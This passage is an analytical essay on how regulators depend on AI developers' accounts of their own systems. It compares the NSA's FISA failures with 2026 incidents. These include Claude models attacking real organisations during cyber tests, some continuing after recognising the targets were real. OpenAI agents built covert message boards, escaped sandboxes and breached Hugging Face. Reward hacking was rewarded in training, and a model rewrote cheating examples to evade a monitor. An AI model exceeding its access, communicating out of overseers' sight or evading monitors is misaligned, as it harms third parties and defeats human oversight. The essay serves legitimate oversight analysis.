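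Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is much easier. OpenAI says this text is generally easy to interpret and monitor today, but this may change if models learn to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it. The Mythos Preview result suggests the text can already omit information an overseer would want.

### The test environments that Anthropic thought were sealed

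Anthropic tests how well a model can attack computer systems before releasing it. In one kind of test, the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, provided some of the test environments. Anthropic believed these environments had no internet access and told the model so in its instructions.

They did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms and says neither knew about it until late July. In six test runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model publicly released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

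Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified the three cases in a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had therefore held its false belief for at least three months. By the time of its report, it had been able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

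This case is most like the NSA's broken filter. Both organisations relied on a barrier without checking that it worked. In this case, trying to connect to the outside world from each test machine would have exposed the fault. Anthropic says that careful checks like this beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic also had evidence in its records for months without examining it thoroughly, much as the NSA collected upstream traffic for three years without counting the domestic messages. The misunderstanding with Irregular resembles the confusion over "archived data", though Anthropic does not explain what each firm had assumed.

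The mistake also affected the models' behaviour, because Anthropic had passed its false belief on to them. Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems a fair account of the open connection, but a less convincing one of the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. In two of those runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. No one could have predicted this difference just from knowing exactly how the network was set up.

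### Warnings that did not reach the right people at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident involved a more complicated failure. Its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take other actions by themselves. In many tests, the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or contact with one another, but they could fetch software from a shared internal service. They began leaving messages for one another there, and later used the service to reach the internet.

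People at OpenAI noticed the agents' activity early. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent left the first message on 12 May, and agents had reached the internet through the service by 26 May. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

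The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. The next day, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They closed the known weaknesses, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

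Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents had been involved until 20 July, after another alert about its own systems. This was nearly eight weeks after the agents had first reached the internet through the shared service.

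As with the NSA's alert list, some staff knew an important fact that did not reach the people who had to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two independent research organisations that examined the incident, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account of May and June is therefore hard to check.

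OpenAI's inventory of its own models was also incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything running on the family of research models involved. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family and shut it down. This version had little traffic, so the omission may have done no harm, but it happened while the whole company was looking for these models. It resembles the NSA's late discovery of the second phone-records tool.

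### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

OpenAI then searched the reasoning text from its training runs to find where the behaviour came from. It found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and that they sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

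OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that required this. It says unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors, combined with the scale of its training, make it difficult to ensure that agents can solve every task in the intended way. Better records would reduce this engineering problem, but even a developer with a perfect list of faulty tasks might not foresee what a model would learn from them. OpenAI believes the message boards grew out of other training, in which it had deliberately taught agents to work together using a tool it provided. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reached it only after the incident.

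The evaluation had a similar flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The evaluation's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The agents also wrongly concluded from the public version of the evaluation that OpenAI would check how they had found each answer, so some kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer they needed. OpenAI's own version had no such check.

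OpenAI had the records it needed to measure these habits during training. Its later analysis showed that agents tried to probe their surroundings more often as one training run went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The same analysis might not have worked in May, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring software.

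In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with its products. A regulator who tested only the product could therefore have concluded that the model was fairly safe, even though the same model was much more dangerous inside the company.

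### Three faults that users noticed first

Developers can miss faults in the software that runs a finished model, even though this software is ordinary engineering and should be easier to understand. In August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the problem. The company began investigating late that month and found three separate bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

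One bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change on 29 August made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on every platform two weeks later. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions from 25 August to 2 September.

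The third bug is the most relevant to lost knowledge. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. After the workaround was removed, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results.

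The engineers understood the problem they were fixing, but apparently nobody understood everything the workaround did. This case most resembles the NSA's phone-records system, where knowledge was scattered, and the repair went wrong much as the agency's first attempt to fix the alert list did. The faulty shortcut was hard to find because its results could change with unrelated factors, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools on.

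Anthropic also trusted its evaluations too much. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so test scores can stay high while individual answers get worse. Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting when engineers could look at users' conversations. Anthropic's earlier evaluations did not measure what users received. It has since developed more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

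### Reasoning that graders were not supposed to see

Developers check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. This works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader scores its attempts to determine its reward. If the grader can see the reasoning, an attempt that openly describes cheating may score lower than one that cheats without mentioning it. Over many attempts, training could teach the model to keep cheating but leave it out of its reasoning.

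In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published report on that model, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, in tasks involving computer use, office work and some scientific subjects. The error had also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so its December statement may have been correct.

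Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts two other exposures of the chain of thought (CoT) at the company. One, a separate error in training Opus 4.6, affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples. The other involved the older Claude Opus 4, and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT. This second case resembles the dispute over "archived data", which was also about what a rule required.

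Redwood suspects, though it calls this speculation, that many groups at Anthropic built training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If Redwood is right, knowledge was scattered at Anthropic as it was at the NSA, and Anthropic also had a safeguard that it assumed was working.

The larger error should have been easy to detect. Redwood suggests that someone could have checked exactly what the grader received in 100 random samples. With an exposure rate of 8 per cent, the chance of finding at least one faulty case among them is more than 99.9 per cent. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The person checking would also have to know that graders were not supposed to see the reasoning. The same kind of check would have exposed the NSA's Internet metadata violation.

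Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. Redwood points out that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought. Redwood also praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently not using its models' reasoning to calculate rewards.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built software to detect such errors automatically, and a scan of past training runs showed that graders had been given the chain of thought (CoT) of several recent models. One affected grader was used in 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports these facts in its examination of OpenAI's account ("RL" is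 reinforcement learning). The outside experts who had praised OpenAI had been wrong too, and could not have known it from public information.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer mostly agreed, but gave an example of what these tests could miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the overall measure stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had hidden something like this at perhaps 3 per cent.

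That number is a rough guess, and a better one would require knowing how much training OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. The pipeline error was easy to describe once the software found it, but even the people who had all the records found it much harder to establish how the error affected the model.

### What the developers' own discoveries show

These cases also count in the developers' favour. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests although no victim had complained, and told the affected organisations what it found. OpenAI searched for errors in completed training runs. Both companies published details that embarrassed them. Redwood criticised Anthropic's processes but thanked it for its openness.

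Anthropic has also run a kind of test on one of its safeguards that the NSA did not run on its filters. It gave a key part of its training monitor a set of realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The monitor flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough for staff to treat them as a severe problem. It was unreliable on some others, including cases in which a model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor normally caught. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at each, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent fell below that level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh, because it doesn't train its models against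 the monitor.

These figures are much more useful to a regulator than an assurance that the monitor works. But they cover only types of cheating that Anthropic already knew about, so they cannot measure how many unknown types the monitor misses.

The discoveries also often depended on outsiders. Users' complaints started the 2025 investigation, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its tests. OpenAI's own alerts led it to the Hugging Face incident, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and helped confirm the connection. The grading errors are the best examples of companies finding problems on their own. Published cases cannot show how many errors companies have missed or kept to themselves.

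### Code that nobody has written by hand

NSA engineers each knew part of the phone-records system, so the review team could work out how the whole system worked by asking them. If AI writes the code, a system could have parts that no person knows well. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

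That figure measures who wrote the code, so the claim that fewer people now understand it is only an inference. An engineer can approve a change after checking that it does what it should, without working out every effect it might have on other parts of the system. If engineers approve many more changes than they could have written, each probably knows a smaller share of the system in detail. The errors described above had other known causes, including a misunderstanding between two firms and a workaround whose effects engineers had misjudged. The workaround shows that a company can lose track of what its code does within eight months, regardless of who wrote it.

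Redwood Research argues that errors like the exposed reasoning will become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI. Current models mainly try to do well on whatever their training might check, so they may miss faults that no test covers. This prediction fits the case well, because a training environment can run smoothly while its grader receives text it shouldn't.

AI can also help developers recover this knowledge. Software can read far more code and records than a team of engineers can, and OpenAI's automatic scan found errors that its staff had missed in several models. An engineer who doesn't understand a component could ask Claude to explain it, but the answer would be another description of the system that someone would still have to check against the code.

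## What can AI regulators demand, and how much do they take on trust?

AI regulators can hire engineers and run a model themselves, which no FISA Court judge could do with an NSA system. But most of what they know about how a model was trained comes from its developer. The European Union can force a developer to open its model to inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developer's agreement, and American states mostly collect documents from developers. The US federal government has given the leading role to the NSA, whose descriptions of its own systems misled the FISA Court for years.

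### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to check their compliance. The documentation covers the model's design, how the developer trained it, what the training was meant to optimise and where the data came from. The Commission therefore sees the training pipeline as the developer describes it. A FISA judge had much the same power to order more facts from the applicant.

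Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can use these powers if the information it already has is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The first ground would have been little help in August 2006, when Judge Howard received a report that looked complete but was wrong. The second is more promising, because the office can act on a concern about the model even when the paperwork looks complete. However, Article 92 grants access to "the model", and it is unclear how much of the training pipeline that includes. The graders that wrongly received reasoning text at Anthropic and OpenAI were part of that pipeline.

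A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and can ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf. The panel, which had no counterpart at the FISA Court, can therefore raise a suspicion that neither the developer nor the office has.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The inclusion of negligence may matter more than the amount, because the Commission would not have to prove intent. Developers therefore have a reason to check their descriptions before they send them. In 2009, by contrast, the Justice Department could argue that nobody at the NSA had wilfully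 broken an order, and the court penalised no one.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent requests for information that month. Its ability to use the answers depends on its staff. In 2025 the Commission said the whole office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. In 2013 the NSA had about 300 people working on compliance alone, and they belonged to the same agency as the engineers.

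### Britain's tests by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory power to demand anything. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. The institute's own researchers design and run the tests, and it says it has more than 100 technical staff.

Because access depends on goodwill, the developer has considerable influence over which version of a model the institute receives. The version can matter a great deal. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident, the model was much safer with the finished product's instructions and software than without them. A developer that misdescribed the version it supplied would face no specific penalty, though it would risk losing the institute's trust.

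### What the states collect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty is useful because the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests inside the companies, but officials see only the developer's own summary.

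The act also prohibits materially false statements about these risks, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption makes California's rule weaker than the EU's against honest mistakes. The NSA lawyer who drafted the August 2006 report, for example, could have claimed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar published frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess the largest developers. False statements and missing reports can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois's law also requires an outside audit. An auditor can examine records that state officials never see, if the developer is required to open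 them.

State laws would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). California, for instance, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

The federal arrangement is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". The order contains no public definition of that term. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

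Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These could be companies that run critical infrastructure, and they may get access well before the public does. The order rules out any licence or permit requirement for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

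Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's judgment. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His complaint about the procedure is fair, but the order attaches no duty to the NSA's label.

De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that while officials were developing the framework, an export control order forced Anthropic to shut down its frontier models for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Companies that watched this happen may not feel free to refuse, even though the framework is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with broad participation could become something companies have to follow.

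The order gives the government access to models but does not mention training data, reward signals or test environments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participating companies might face closer questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of simulated attacks on it. The companies themselves would answer those questions. The service also warns that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks, and that major developers might not take part.

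The order has no penalty for a false answer. A general federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government about something material. That would deter a developer from hiding a known danger, but it would not cover a misunderstanding like the one over "archived data".

### A framework that companies had to remember

A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was ready by its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The administration still decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details.

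Some of the contents reached the press anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several offices would conduct the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

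Testing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to learn what the public version can do, but it would have missed the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests. Axios found that by September the framework still had no process for publicly reporting incidents before a model's release.

According to the same report, officials presented the final rules to companies at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies were largely working from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The NSA and the FISA Court's judges read two words of the court's order differently for almost three years, even though everyone involved could consult the written text. If terms are undefined and a company has no copy of the rules, it and the government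 could easily disagree without noticing.

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret questions also make a better test, because developers can end up training models on public ones. But these are reasons to keep the test secret, not the thresholds that determine whom a rule covers. De Mooy notes that export control rules have long published thresholds for things like encryption strength and computing hardware while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified, so a developer could tell whether a rule applied to it.

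Outsiders have started to contest the secrecy. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework.

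### The civilian testers

Until June, the federal body best known for testing frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. In the spring of 2026, the government reached broader agreements with technology companies but had no power to block a release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

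Days after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He noted that the centre's assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alerted developers and businesses to security weaknesses. Publication also lets other researchers check the centre's methods, which is an easy way to find its mistakes.

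The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that the centre developed with Scale AI. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. This is evidence that the centre still does technical work and that partners can publish some of it. We can't infer from this whether the centre may again publish its own assessments of American models.

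### The White House accord and the bodies that followed

On 29 September, executives from six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord with Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems. It also promises to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to make a committee of independent board members responsible for fixing problems.

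Unlike the executive order, the accord covers training. It would also have been relevant to several of the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI, because auditors are supposed to assess whether controls and monitoring work as intended. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor and there is no common testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. The auditors report to the board committee, so a regulator might never see what they find.

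On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name follows a 29 September order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in much official writing. The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. After its first meeting in mid-October, Clayton talked mainly about foreign espionage and the need to protect infrastructure (Frudd, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, 2026). The force's published remit does not include inspecting models.

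The most useful development since then is probably a set of ten voluntary practices that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October. They concern incidents in which AI agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that break their operator's rules or controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise companies to test their containment measures before relying on them. They also advise companies to confirm that monitoring, logs, shutdown mechanisms and limits on outside connections work before restarting agents after an incident.

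Anthropic could have found its open internet connection this way, and the NSA could have found its broken filter. The guidance also asks companies to bring in external auditors and to report incidents and near misses to the government, beyond what the law already requires.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as coordinating investigations and prosecutions involving AI, especially misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The task force could conceivably take up a case against a developer that deliberately deceived the government, but it has no role in checking developers' technical accounts of their systems.

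### The powers compared

| Regime | What officials can demand | What they see | Who does the technical work | What follows a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, further information and access to the model | Documents first, then the model and source code if the office evaluates it | The developer, and the office or its appointed experts in an evaluation | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for negligence |
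| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing without the developer's agreement | The versions of a model that the developer provides | The institute's own researchers | No specific penalty |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports, and in Illinois an outside audit | Documents | The developer, and in Illinois also an auditor | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
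| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, although developers can offer access | Closed models close to release | The NSA and other agencies | No specific penalty, but deliberate lies may be a crime |
| White House accord | Nothing | No guaranteed access to the model or the audit | The company and its external auditor | No penalty |

### What the developer still supplies

These bodies are better placed than the FISA Court, partly because a regulator with access to a model can run it and compare the results with the developer's claims. If a company said its model could not find serious software flaws, the NSA or the British institute could give the model some software and check. Walton had no equivalent test for the alert list.

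Developers also face scrutiny from the kinds of outsiders who had no access to the NSA's systems. Customers, rivals and independent researchers can all try a public model, and in 2025 Claude's users noticed faults that Anthropic's own tests had missed. The people in the phone-records database couldn't complain about a system they knew nothing about. But this outside scrutiny mostly begins at release, and outsiders know almost as little about a model that a company uses only internally as they did about the NSA's systems.

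The developer remains the main source on everything that happened before the regulator received the model. Only its records could show whether a grader had seen the chain of thought, which tasks were impossible in the training environment, or whether another version was still running. Regulators may get answers under Article 91 of the EU AI Act or through informal talks in the UK, but, like the FISA judges, they first have to know what to ask.

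A joint statement on 2 December shows how much the federal government relies on companies to disclose what they find. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed the problem with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA is one of the best organisations in the world for judging such a claim, but it could judge this one because the companies told the government about it, much as the court learned about bundled messages in 2011 because the Justice Department told it.

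### Who can correct the NSA?

The NSA has much more technical expertise than the court did. It employs specialists in attacking and defending computer systems, who may well design a better test of cyber capabilities than a civilian regulator could. But they can still make mistakes. A benchmark might leave out an important kind of attack, or a configuration error might prevent the model from using its tools. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability. The NSA could then tell the White House, in good faith, that a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

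Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centres already work with the Defense Department and have secure facilities, and Liu argues that they have no stake in the result. She accepts that their assessment would take extra time and money.

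The criticism is slightly too strong, because the order requires the director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, whose staff could raise objections. Developers could too, if the agency showed them its results. But consultation did not help with "archived data", because three NSA offices shared the same misreading of the term. The order also requires no unclassified report to Congress, as Hickok points out, and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. An error could last for years, particularly if it made a model look safe, because neither the developer nor the agency would have an obvious reason to question a passing result.

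The NSA is also a customer. At an event in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" and described extensive discussions with developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish whether the pre-release programme was fully operating or whether any company had supplied a model through it. The article also cites reporting that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test military defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

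Using these models gives the agency practical knowledge of them, which should make it a better judge. It also gives the agency a reason to stay on good terms with their developers, and perhaps to value a hacking ability that a regulator would want to restrict. In a separate memorandum, the president told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Nothing public suggests that the agency's use of the models has distorted an assessment, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the benchmark, the threshold and the results are all classified.

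### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, describes a related problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its makers may be unable to explain. The second is the secrecy around national security decisions. The public relies on overseers such as congressional committees, judges, inspectors general and government lawyers to look inside the second box. Deeks argues that AI makes their work harder, because even someone with a security clearance may not be able to tell why a system produced a result, or whether the agency used it lawfully and competently.

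Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining AI systems each make the other harder to address. When nobody can fully explain a system, the usual response is to let many people test it in different ways, but secrecy reduces the number who can. Secrecy is usually handled by having a few trusted people examine the agency's reasons, which works less well when the agency's decision depended on a model whose outputs can't be reliably explained.

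The FISA Court's experience supports the part of the argument about secrecy. Secrecy and poor communication were enough to mislead the judges for years, even though the surveillance system could be explained. A system built around a language model would be both secret and hard to explain. Kosiba has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. But several NSA offices checked the phone-records programme before 2009 and missed the problem with the alert list.

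Deeks writes about the government's own use of AI, so her argument fits the NSA's work with Mythos better than its role as an examiner. When the NSA assesses a commercial model, only part of the process is inside the second box. The developer keeps a copy of the model and can test it and publish the results, and many other people can do the same once the model is released. Neither the developer nor the public can see how the government reached its decision. This secrecy matters most when a model is never released or goes only to trusted partners.

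The argument applies much less to the other regimes. Company secrets also limit what outsiders can learn in Europe and California, but a developer can challenge a fine in court, and the EU's scientific panel can question a developer's claims. In the United States, outsiders used to be able to challenge CAISI's findings in a similar way. Anyone who doubted what it published about DeepSeek could test DeepSeek's models, which are free to download, and dispute the result.

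## How can a developer's account of its own system be made reliable?

A regulator that depends on a developer's account needs the developer to catch errors before submitting it. The NSA's descriptions of its systems were wrong because nobody knew the whole system, people who knew a fact did not correct the document that misstated it, and the agency and the court read the same words differently. The NSA had also neither counted what its equipment collected nor tested a filter it relied on. Fairly ordinary engineering practices can guard against all of these failures, but they do less to prevent deliberate deception because the developer runs them.

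### A map of the pipeline

To start the map, engineers list everything that shapes or tests a model, including the training data, the graders and the text each one receives, the test environments, and every route from those environments to another network. Lawyers list every promise the company has made about these things. The two groups then compare each promise with the components it affects. For example, if the company has promised not to train on a model's chain of thought, they look up every grader and read a few real samples of what it receives.

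This mainly helps when different teams each know part of a system. Reading real samples also shows what the system handles in practice. The best evidence for the method is the NSA's 2009 review, which worked in a similar way and found nine new problems. One of them shows why a map should cover people's permissions as well as software. The NSA had assigned the same staff to maintain an old program for viewing phone contacts and to build its replacement. Their access to the court-restricted records carried over, so they unknowingly searched those records 20 times in under five months while testing the new program. The searches complied with the court's orders at the time, but nobody had intended them.

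An AI developer also has to map how its models affect one another, since a misaligned model might write training examples for its successor or grade the successor's answers. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI says staff should be able to easily find every later use of a misaligned model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

Part of a developer's map of its system should come from the running system, because a map that staff draw from memory leaves out whatever they have all forgotten. For example, the second phone-records tool used a digital certificate to get into the database, so a list of certificate holders would probably have revealed the tool to people who had never heard of it. Even with such a map, someone has to check the data itself, as the NSA showed when it failed to notice its Internet metadata violation.

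### Words that mean the same to everyone

The NSA and the FISA Court understood the term "archived data" differently for almost three years without knowing it. AI developers use several words that could cause similar misunderstandings.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it has many types and degrees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under that division, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in research, so a promise about deployed models would not have covered them.

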